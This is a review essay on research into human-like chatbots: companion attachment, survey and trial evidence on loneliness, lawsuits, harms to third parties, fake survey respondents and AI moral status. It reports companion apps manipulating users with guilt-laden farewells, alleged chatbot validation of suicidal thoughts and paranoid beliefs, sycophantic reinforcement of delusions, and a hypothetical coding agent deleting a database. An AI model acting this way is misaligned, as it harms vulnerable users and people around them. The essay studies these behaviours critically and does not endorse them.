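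De Freitas argues that people's bonds with companion systems are attachments in the psychologist's sense because they show four established signs. People want to stay close to the companion, are distressed at losing it, turn to it for comfort, and get the confidence from it to go and do other things. Psychologists call the last sign a secure base. De Freitas admits that it has the weakest evidence, but it matters most for telling a healthy attachment from dependence. If a chatbot were a secure base for someone, that person would be more likely to spend time with other people.

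The evidence for distress at loss is better. Users of Replika, a companion app, wrote sadder posts on Reddit after the company removed erotic role-play, and some mentioned losing their companion's personality altogether. When asked to imagine losing various things, active users expected to mourn their Replika more than any other technology but less than a pet. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except close family. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. The Replika comparisons cover only current users, so they omit people who tried the app, felt no attachment and deleted it.

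### What users have reported

Users' own posts provide some of the most detailed accounts of dependence. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analyzed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. Some of these users felt obliged to attend to what they saw as the chatbot's needs and emotions. Most other technologies that people overuse, such as slot machines, don't create this sense of obligation. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), users also described the chatbot as close and always present, then reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed it.

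Researchers sorted 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations, shared by 10,149 users, into six kinds of harm, which *CoMPASS* (2026) lists as relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. Dependence is not on the list because the categories describe the chatbot's behavior, not its effect on the user.

Neither collection can show how common these problems are, because people post conversations that are funny, shocking or upsetting and rarely post routine ones. De Freitas puts the number of Replika users at 2.5 million, so the people who shared the excerpts are about 0.4 percent of them. The posts are still good evidence that such experiences occur, and they include a feeling of obligation that researchers might never have thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

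Surveys reach users who don't post online. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Those who used it for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily, confided a lot and had little support from other people. A single survey can't show whether the lower well-being came before or after the companionship use.

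For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later and confided in them more. How much they used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. But those who were most engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

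The link from chatbot use to less time with people, and from there to lower well-being, is very weak. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average (more than about 84 percent of users, if use follows a bell curve) would spend 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.15 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of roughly 0.025 standard deviations, which nobody would notice in their own life. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so users may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing their friends less. And 63 percent of the original participants didn't return, so the results may be missing either the worst cases or the happiest.

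### Lonely people may seek out companions

All such comparisons are subject to selection bias, because people who choose to use companions may already differ from those who don't. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a November 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and this group reported more loneliness. The researchers wrote that they could not determine whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

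Selection alone can create a large gap in loneliness between people who use companion systems and people who don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones (150 people) and a fifth of the others (140 people) use a companion system. If the systems have no effect on loneliness, 52 percent of users are lonely (150 of 290), compared with 21 percent of non-users (150 of 710). If the systems instead help a fifth of the lonely users stop being lonely, 41 percent of users are still lonely, about twice the rate among non-users, so a survey comparing the two groups would make a helpful product look harmful.

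De Freitas describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 90 percent were lonely, compared with 53 percent in similar student populations. It would be surprising if Replika had caused most of that difference, since lonely people are probably more likely to seek out an AI companion. But a product that attracts lonely people could also make them lonelier.

### Farewell messages that keep users talking

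The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from how companion chatbots respond when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. On five of the apps, the chatbots answered some goodbyes with messages that made it harder to leave. Across all six, 37 percent of farewells received such a message. Some made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). Others hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character grabbing the user's wrist.

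Experiments with about 3,300 American adults tested whether such messages work. Manipulative farewells increased participants' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Even an increase that large may amount to only a few extra messages, which is not dependence. But the effect is more striking because participants had only just started using the chatbot.

De Freitas explains the effect through two psychological systems. The attachment system makes people seek comfort when they are upset, and the caregiving system makes them give comfort when someone else seems upset. A companion that appears to suffer when the user leaves engages both, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. This explanation fits the Replika users who felt obliged to meet the chatbot's needs.

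The caregiving explanation fits the experiments less well. De Freitas and colleagues traced the longer stays mainly to curiosity and anger, and some people stayed to object. Guilt may matter more to someone who has talked to the same character for a year. De Freitas predicts this and proposes an experiment that would first strengthen people's attachment, then test whether the appeals keep them in the conversation longer. Until someone runs it, the explanation is plausible for long-term users but not established.

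The audit doesn't show that anyone designed the messages to have this effect. The apps could also have learned to act like a clinging lover from romantic fiction in their training data, or because companies rewarded long conversations. Intent matters in assigning blame, but it matters less in deciding what a company should do once it knows about the effect. One of the six apps sent no such messages, so a companion product can evidently work without them.

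### Randomized trials, 2025 to 2026

Random assignment deals with selection bias because chance decides who gets which treatment. OpenAI and MIT ran the first large trial, reported in Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Over four weeks, 981 people sent a chatbot more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Neither variation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

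Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whatever their group. This doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely, because the trial didn't randomly assign how much each person used it, and people who were already doing worse may have chosen to use it more. A voice or a personal topic made no detectable difference, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that using one is harmless.

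Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day study with OpenAI, also of 981 people and apparently the same trial. Daily conversations made people more inclined to discuss personal problems with AI and less inclined to discuss them with other people, but only when the conversations turned personal. In two shorter experiments, participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI system, then had a five-minute chat with one or the other, assigned at random. They rated the AI system's support as better only if they had wanted to talk to AI. Yet talking to it made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had wanted a person. People can therefore become more inclined toward AI support without having sought it, though a stated preference for AI does not show that someone has given up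 their friends.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is more informative about design, because the researchers varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. By adding or subtracting different amounts of it, they made five versions of the same Llama model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the trial talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

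The friendlier versions increased attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, people who used them scored 6 points higher than people who used the colder versions on sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling understood, and 6 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. The friendlier versions did not significantly improve emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04).

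Friendly versions of the model were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. For 23 percent of participants, sadness at parting grew while their liking for the model fell. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency forming, and calculate that a friendly version would produce one extra case for every 23 people who used it instead of a cold one. "Dependency" is too strong a word, because they measured sadness when conversations ended, which is a sign of attachment. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Nobody had shown that these participants couldn't stop using the model or were neglecting anyone.

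A moderately friendly version had the strongest effects, while the friendliest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to moderately friendly. Companies that adjust their models to please users in single conversations would tend to move toward that moderate level, because friendliness is most appealing at first.

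*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller trial, is somewhat reassuring. It assigned people either to chat with a companion or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. De Freitas reports a sample of 183 and no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could miss a modest effect, but an irresistible companion would presumably have been more habit-forming than word games.

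In the newest trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person (0.18) and having more social support (0.10), but their mood and general well-being did not change measurably. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

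About 84 percent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3 percent of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the break they asked family or colleagues things they would normally have asked AI. If the result is right, a chatbot can leave someone lonelier without any attachment, dependence or manipulation, just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked other people, such as calling their mother about a recipe.

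There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who stayed off AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, while those who stayed off for one day earned less than $6. In the two-week group, 14 percent dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26 percent in the one-day group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. They had also designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on the figure.

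Trials like these are poor at detecting rare, severe harm. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent, a trial with 2,028 participants would include about two such people, and their scores would barely change the average. Four weeks may also be too short, and no ethics committee would let researchers encourage dependence in people already in crisis. Much of the public evidence on the most severe harms comes from court cases.

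### Deaths and delusions alleged in lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become intensely attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character, and that the defendants had released a product dangerous for children. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. The ruling assumed her allegations were true without deciding whether they were, and the settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

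Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. In November OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

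Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California that month. Four concerned suicides, and three concerned psychological harm to people who survived. Allan Brooks, one of the survivors, alleged that ChatGPT had persuaded him he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. As of January 2026, no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or delusions.

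These cases are unusually well documented in that chat records can show exactly what a system printed and when, but the records can't show what would have happened without the system. A teenager may confide in a chatbot because he is already suicidal, so selection is a problem in individual cases too. But a chatbot can still increase the danger to someone already at risk, and a company may be at fault for failing to respond to signs of a crisis even if it did not cause the crisis.

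Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that harm usually builds up over a relationship in which each message is warm and appropriate, so searching conversation records for one terrible reply may miss it. For example, a user who mentions that a neighbor has been watching him gets some sympathy. The next day he gets help thinking through what the neighbor might want, and after a month of small affirmations he believes in a detailed conspiracy. Xu and colleagues make an ethical argument and do not measure how often this happens, but they give a reasonable account of how an agreeable system could strengthen a delusion without ever stating one.

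### Relief, practice and treatment

Companion systems may also have prevented deaths. In the survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 30 volunteered that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. As with the allegations in court, nobody can observe what the users would have done without the app, so the two kinds of testimony deserve to be taken equally seriously.

In experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard explained most of the benefit. Over a week of daily use, people felt relief each day, but it did not build up. Even temporary relief is worth having at night, when friends are asleep.

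Comparing a chatbot with a stranger met only once is a weak test, though. In a longer study that De Freitas also describes, people texted every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and the peer reduced loneliness more. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had briefly met in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Even so, a university could pair nearly everyone with a random peer.

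Relief and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more signs of problematic use. Whether such a user should cut down probably depends on what the companion is replacing. Someone who would otherwise have nobody to talk to loses less by relying on it than someone who has stopped answering a sister's calls.

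In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI partners mostly said the relationship had improved their well-being. One man used companions between therapy sessions and liked that some simply listened, whereas a previous therapist had kept giving him advice and asking whether he had tried it. Another participant wasn't sure whether a companion had given the right answer or "just the answer I wanted to hear", but felt better anyway.

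In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which De Freitas cites, 18 percent had used AI companions to practice social interactions. It is much less certain whether this practice helps them in conversations with other people. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, chatbot users reported a growing wish to connect with other people during the first two weeks, though such a wish doesn't necessarily lead to more connection. Users who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, but the trial found no overall improvement.

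Chatbots designed for mental health have the best evidence of benefit. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave college students a wellness app for six weeks. These students became slightly less lonely (0.03 standard deviations) and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging (0.04) than students who didn't get the app. These effects are even smaller than the harm that Zhao and colleagues found from ordinary AI use, so it would be inconsistent to celebrate the benefit and dismiss the harm. De Freitas worked on the app trial.

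In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave some of them a chatbot called Therabot and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among the depressed participants had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. This shows that Therabot can be better than nothing for several weeks, but the trial did not compare it with a therapist. The team had trained Therabot on therapy dialogues that experts helped to write, and staff monitored the conversations so that they could step in if someone was at risk, a protection that ordinary chatbots usually lack.

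## Effects on society beyond the user

Everyone in the trials of companion and therapy chatbots had agreed to take part, but chatbots also affect people who never agreed to anything. An effect is social if it reaches people who never used the system, or if it exists only in aggregate. When a chatbot's flattering advice convinces Dan that he owes nobody an apology, it also harms Ruth, who wasn't in the conversation. Fake answers to an opinion poll do harm only in aggregate, because no single one hurts anyone, but enough of them can mislead a whole country about what its people think.

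Researchers know much less about effects on society than about effects on users. They can give a chatbot to some people and not to others and compare the two groups, but they can't do the same with whole societies.

### Two maps of the harms

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas and marked each as already observed or only anticipated. They did not assess the benefits. Most of the risks, such as leaks of private data and the environmental cost of running models, have little to do with seeming human. Only three are specific to conversational systems: users may overestimate a system that seems human, someone may exploit their trust, and a "female assistant" may reinforce stereotypes about women.

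Freire and colleagues list a different set of 21 concerns, all about anthropomorphism. They sort them into five groups: epistemic (what people believe), affective (what they feel), human agency (whether they keep control of their decisions and skills), normative (who has duties or rights, and who is to blame), and societal and institutional.

Neither team sorts harms by who suffers them. For example, Freire and colleagues list the manipulation of individual customers as a societal risk and dehumanization, which could affect anyone, as a normative one. The lists are useful for finding possible harms but don't explain how a harm would spread from a user to other people.

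### Which harms add up

Some harms to individuals become large simply because they affect many people. If fraudsters using cloned voices take $2,000 from each of 50,000 families, the total loss is $100 million. Small effects on loneliness add up in the same way, as long as the total also includes people who became less lonely.

Other harms depend on a further step. A man who swears at his female-voiced assistant when he is alone harms women only if the habit carries over to how he treats people, or if other people copy it. Evidence about how he treats the assistant can't show that either happens.

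Institutions can also spread the harm to people who don't use chatbots. If a health service replaces its counselors with chatbots, patients who would never confide in a chatbot lose their counselor too. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, that society is cutting the money for therapy and social work while technology companies offer chatbots as the remedy. Trials of therapy chatbots can't test this argument about political choices, because they compare a chatbot with a waiting list whose length is itself a political choice.

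### Female voices and "proper" language

Companies have mostly designed voice assistants to take orders like a secretary, and for years gave them female voices by default. In 2019 UNESCO argued that such assistants "reflect, reinforce and spread gender bias", as Abercrombie and colleagues report. Women become the "face" of mistakes in products that mostly men designed, and a voice that stays polite under harassment suggests that harassment is acceptable. People may come to expect the same deference from real women, including those who have never owned an assistant.

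Studies support the parts of this argument that concern machines and their users. When people curse at assistants, they often use gendered slurs, and researchers have found systems that replied submissively. As measured by HumT, a human-like tone in written replies was associated with femininity and low status. Cheng and colleagues also found that chatbot replies sounded more human than ordinary web text. They attribute this to the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which would mean that developers could change it.

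Neither team measured whether people treat women worse after using an assistant, so that claim rests on argument rather than data. Someone who shouts slurs at a machine may already have been sexist, in which case the assistant reveals the attitude without causing it. A gender-neutral voice might not help much, because listeners still heard a man or a woman in Q, a voice its designers meant to be genderless.

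Speech systems make more mistakes with dialects that differ from those in their training data, where white, affluent American speech dominates, so other speakers have to change how they talk or do without the service. Abercrombie and colleagues call this a form of language policing, and they cite studies of people who switch to a more standard variety so that a machine will understand them. A voice-operated ticket machine with no personality could do the same harm, but a human-like persona may add to it, because a voice that seems to know everything lends prestige to its accent. Bender points out that Apple released Siri in 2011 but didn't offer African American voices for it until 2021.

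Chatbots may also influence the language of people who never use them, who could pick up chatbot phrases from colleagues. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) mentions a 2025 Max Planck Institute paper in which researchers found that people had been repeating chatbots' descriptions and syntax. Copying is not harmful in itself, since people have always borrowed phrases from newspapers and television. It would become harmful if, say, teachers or employers began to treat the chatbots' style as correct and marked down people who didn't use it.

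### Talking about machines as people, and people as machines

Bender uses "dehumanization" to mean the state of mind of seeing people as less than fully human, acts that express or imply that state of mind, and the experience of being seen or treated this way. In her sense, people are fully human if they have all human rights, have an inner life equal to anyone else's, and are welcomed as their whole selves.

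She describes six ways in which the AI industry dehumanizes people, and several have little to do with mimicry. Software that claims to detect criminality from a photograph of a face would be just as bad if its output were only a number. Mimicry matters more for what Baria and Cross call the computational metaphor, in which the brain is a computer and the computer is a brain. They write that this metaphor leads people to credit the human mind with "less complexity than is owed" and the computer with too much wisdom.

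In a 1985 talk that Bender quotes, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that people who describe machines in human terms also start describing people in mechanical ones. He gave the example of writers on computer-assisted learning, who he thought had reduced education to something like training Pavlov's dog. Bender encountered something similar after "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared, when people began asking how they could know that she wasn't a stochastic parrot herself. She decided not to have conversations with anyone who wouldn't take her humanity as a starting point.

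One of Bender's examples of dehumanization is less convincing. In 2021 the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas pointed out that blind and Deafblind people form concepts without sight or hearing, and suggested that language models might form concepts too. Bender replies that he dehumanizes disabled people by comparing them to something plainly not human. But his argument works only if Deafblind people have as full a set of concepts as anyone else. A Deafblind reader might still feel demeaned, and Bender's definition includes that experience. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people can dehumanize someone without thinking less of them.

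The general argument also depends on the comparison with machines lowering people's view of humans. It could instead raise their view of machines, or change neither. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill tested this in a series of experiments, described in *AI-induced dehumanization* (2025). Participants who had encountered machines with seemingly human social and emotional abilities later saw people as less human and were more accepting of poor treatment of them. These experiments test the effect directly, but it may not last or change how people behave outside the experiment.

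Researchers could get better evidence by giving some people a warm assistant with a name and others a plain one for several months, then observing how patiently they deal with a call-center worker who makes a mistake. The experiments on sycophantic advice came closest, since they measured how willing people were to make amends to someone else. They showed that a chatbot can change how people intend to treat each other, but the likely cause was that it had told them they were right, and they may not have seen the other person as any less human.

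People might also underrate themselves. Freire and colleagues discuss Burgess's argument that users who credit a machine with intelligence can fail to recognize their own part in the result. A student might type an original idea into a chatbot, get it back in polished sentences and decide that the chatbot is the clever one. Burgess calls this self-dehumanization. The term is rather strong, but the mistake could matter to a student who stops trying to have ideas.

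The most tangible harm is to workers who label training data, screen violent material and step in when a system fails, and who may never use the finished product. On the online platforms that hire them, clients often see only an ID number for each worker, which Bender says encourages clients to treat workers as interchangeable software parts. Researchers have observed these working conditions directly. Human-like design helps hide this labor, because customers have little reason to wonder who trained a chatbot that seems to think for itself. Customers also rarely see the people who make their clothes, so mimicry adds to an old problem. Weidinger and colleagues left these workers out of their list of risks because they considered only the risks of operating a model, not of training it.

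### Blaming "the AI"

A chatbot can't be held responsible for what it says, but the company behind it can. If many people forget that the company is responsible, this could affect society as well as individual users.

Freire and colleagues report research by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument influences how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. The finding concerns people's judgments and doesn't show how often companies benefit from this effect in practice. The philosopher Adriana Placani warns that people may start to judge whether the AI itself is trustworthy, as if it were capable of goodwill. People who are angry with a system can also make this mistake. For example, they might successfully campaign to have a "rogue" chatbot deleted while the managers who released it keep their jobs.

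Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia summarized the airline's defense as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this defense and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

The ruling shows that institutions can refuse to let responsibility shift. But most people who lose a few hundred dollars don't go to a tribunal. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs 10,000 customers $100 each, and ten of them complain and win. The company pays $1,000 for $1 million of harm. If customers are less likely to complain when they think "the AI" made the mistake, the company pays even less, although the law holds it fully responsible. Researchers could test fairly easily whether customers do react this way.

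Responsibility can also become hard to trace inside an organization. Freire and colleagues argue that managers who think of a system as intelligent may treat its output as an independent expert's opinion. A bank employee who tells an applicant that "the AI decided" leaves out the people who bought the system, chose its settings and agreed to follow its scores. The applicant, who may never have used the system, doesn't know whom to ask. Scorici and colleagues use "humanwashing" for a related practice, in which a friendly persona makes a product seem harmless, much as a leaf on the label can make a detergent seem environmentally friendly.

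It is sometimes fair to say that a system did something. If a coding agent deletes a customer database halfway through a long task, probably nobody chose that step. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence while people set its goals, limits and conditions of use. On this description, the agent deleted the database, and someone at the company is responsible for having given it permission to delete things.

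### Artificial voices in public discussion

In the Reddit experiment, one research team posted through dozens of accounts. The researchers were trying to change individual minds, but the same method could create a false consensus, the impression that many people hold a view when few do. Suppose 20 people discuss a new bypass, with 12 against it and 8 in favour. Adding ten artificial residents who support it would create an apparent majority of 18 to 12 in favour. A councillor who reads the thread could then vote for a road that most residents don't want, which would affect the people who live beside it even if they never saw the discussion.

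Freire and colleagues cite a warning from the campaign group Public Citizen about "counterfeit people", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for systems that pass as human. Such systems could spread advertising or propaganda on a larger scale than any staff of paid commenters could. The Reddit experiment makes this plausible, but it didn't test whether readers came to misjudge what most people think.

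Opinion can also become less varied when nobody deceives anyone. If many people ask the same assistant about the bypass and then post what they now believe, their comments are sincere but share a source. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. When n people each make an estimate, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

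independent people. With no correlation, 1,000 people are worth 1,000. With a correlation of just 0.1, they are worth about 10. The correlation here is invented, and newspapers and friends also make people's errors similar. But readers can see that two people are quoting the same newspaper, whereas two comments that began with the same chatbot look like two people thinking for themselves. Freire and colleagues raise a similar concern about science, where reliance on the same systems could leave researchers with fewer methods and points of view.

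Opinion surveys are supposed to correct false impressions of what people think, so artificial answers to them are especially damaging. In a poll of 1,000 people that splits 505 to 495, eleven fake respondents can reverse the result. Fewer may be enough if they are presented as members of a group that is hard to reach, because pollsters give answers from such groups extra weight. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, the questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. The study did not measure how many real surveys contain fake respondents. Much of the research on trust in chatbots also uses online participants. If bots fill in those questionnaires, the findings could reflect the output of language models instead of people's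 attitudes toward them.

Systems that mimic humans can also cause real people to be mistaken for fakes. In the study of cloned voices by Barrington and colleagues, listeners correctly identified 61 percent of clones and 67 percent of real voices. If they were equally accurate on the telephone, and 100 of every 1,000 calls used a clone, they would correctly suspect 61 clones and wrongly suspect 297 of the 900 real callers. About 83 percent of the callers they suspected would be genuine. Knowing that clones exist is enough to make people suspect real callers, even if no clone has fooled anyone.

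Suspicion that AI wrote a text can also reduce trust in the person who presents it. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch and colleagues (2019) had participants judge Airbnb hosts by their profiles. When participants believed that the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing, they trusted hosts less if they suspected that AI had written their profiles. An honest host with a slightly stiff style could therefore lose bookings. Kitson mentions an October 2026 paper by researchers in Zurich and Amsterdam, who found AI-generated wording "systematically distinguishable from human communication". That may help a platform that can analyze thousands of posts, but it is less useful to someone judging a single message from a stranger.

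### Friends, families and children

Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy*, published in September 2026, is about how chatbots change relationships between people. In *Who we become when we talk to machines* (Dizikes, 2026), she argues that "people think the empathy of a machine is what empathy is", and then turn away from friends and relatives who seem less empathetic. A friend who is tired, distracted or in a hurry compares badly with a program that is always available. This comparison harms the friend even if she has never used a chatbot.

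Turkle interviewed Brian, a financial consultant who keeps a chatbot with a woman's name open on one of his three screens. After he broke up with a woman who had called him emotionally unavailable, he asked the chatbot whether she had a point. Turkle finds it absurd to ask this of something with no emotions. Brian may also have been examining his behavior for the first time, and he might otherwise have asked nobody.

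In *What happens when AI becomes your friend?*, Kane, DelViscio and colleagues describe Turkle as a psychologist and ethnographer (a researcher who observes people in their own surroundings) who has studied people and computers for four decades. Her interviews are good at showing what a change might feel like from the inside, but not how common it is or whether Brian would have been closer to other people without a chatbot. In the trial where ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, they saw slightly more of other people. But they had mostly used AI for work, so chatbots are unlikely to have raised their standards of empathy.

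Turkle also interviewed families. The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* retells the story of an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who uses the same phone to call his grandparents in China and to talk to ChatGPT. He regards them as the same kind of thing, personalities he can reach by phone. Some parents told her that their children were convinced there was a person inside the device. According to Kitson, Turkle concludes that AI is affecting "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects."

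That claim goes well beyond what the interviews can support. Young children talked about clouds as if they had intentions long before chatbots existed. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which children were unsure whether Amazon's Alexa had feelings, but showing that such devices caused the confusion would require a comparison with children who don't use them. The boy in Chicago may also be right in a limited sense, since ChatGPT and his grandparents both answer when he talks into the phone. It would be more worrying if he thought ChatGPT missed him between calls.

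A Swedish experiment offers firmer evidence about whom children turn to. Kim Astor and colleagues at Uppsala University let 70 children, half aged six and half aged eight, choose between asking a parent by smartphone and asking ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad, according to SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026). The children had seven questions about facts, seven about their own lives and seven about other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything.

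The researchers scored each set of questions from −7 (always the parent) to 7 (always the AI). The scores convert into the following shares of questions that children put to the AI:

| Questions about | Age six | Age eight |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 66% | 65% |
| Other people | 70% | 70% |
| The child's own life | 31% | 20% |

The children did not seem to confuse the AI with a parent. One of them explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Eighty-two percent said the AI could make mistakes. But they treated questions about other people's minds much like questions about the distance to the moon. A question about why another child is staring has no single right answer, and a parent may know that the child is new at school, shy, or still angry about last week.

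Novelty may explain part of the result, since the children had just spent about five minutes playing with the AI, which knew their names and interests. All the children lived in one Swedish university city. The researchers measured what they chose in a single session and did not ask them why.

Astor and colleagues also argue that AI could influence the concepts with which children learn to understand other people. This would affect society even if every answer were sensible. Families differ in how they explain a silence or an insult, and children learn from their friends' families as well as their own. If millions of children asked the same few models about such things, some of that variety could disappear. Enough children use chatbots to make this possible. ANU Reporter's *We need to chat to our kids about AI chatbots* cites an Australian government report in which about four in five people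 aged 10 to 17 said they had chatted with AI tools.

### Moral status and Anthropic's rule against cruelty

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. It is hard to tell whether any AI system has moral status, and mimicry makes it harder because a model trained on human writing can produce a convincing plea for mercy whether or not it feels anything.

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that it would forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, in Business Standard, reported that the rule is for extreme cases. Users can still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can suffer, and says it is highly uncertain about its models' moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AI systems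 are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he considers protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he believes a model that learns during training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

Suleyman objects to what developers teach a model, while Anthropic's rule limits what users may do. A developer can forbid users to torment a model without training the model to value its own welfare, although the rule may appear in later models' training data. His argument is therefore stronger against that kind of training than against the ban.

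Anthropic's rule could also make sense if Claude feels nothing. Immanuel Kant argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard toward other people, and UNESCO made a similar argument about female voice assistants. If abusing machines teaches people to tolerate abuse, the rule protects people who have never used Claude. But this depends on habits carrying over from machines to people, which nobody measured in the research on female voices. Some users may take out their anger on a chatbot and treat their families better as a result.

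Misjudging whether chatbots have feelings could do harm either way. People who wrongly credit chatbots with feelings may feel guilty about deleting one or neglect a person to look after it. Freire and colleagues add that debates about legal personhood for AI could shift liability away from the companies that build it. If people wrongly deny that a system can suffer, they could mistreat it in millions of conversations at once. The median estimate among one group of AI researchers was a 25 percent chance that systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034.

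Freire and colleagues also point out that a system without a human-like mind could conceivably have another kind of mind. Familiar signs of distress would then be a poor guide to which systems matter. The public might worry about a companion chatbot that begs users to stay and ignore a silent program that sorts parcels, even if neither feels anything, or only the program does. This is a philosophical argument that no experiment has settled, but it gives people who take AI welfare seriously a reason to dislike believable mimicry as much as Suleyman might.

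### Radio and other earlier alarms

Parents and critics have worried about new media before. A century ago, according to The Guardian, mothers in Arizona feared that radio programs were "overstimulating, frightening and emotionally overwhelming" for children. Later generations worried about television, video games and tablets. One reply to concerns about chatbots is that society survived all of these and will probably survive chatbots too.

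This history is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting claims like Turkle's about childhood, but a weaker reason to expect no harm. Society would have survived even if television had made people somewhat lonelier, and researchers would have struggled to detect the change because they had no comparable country without television.

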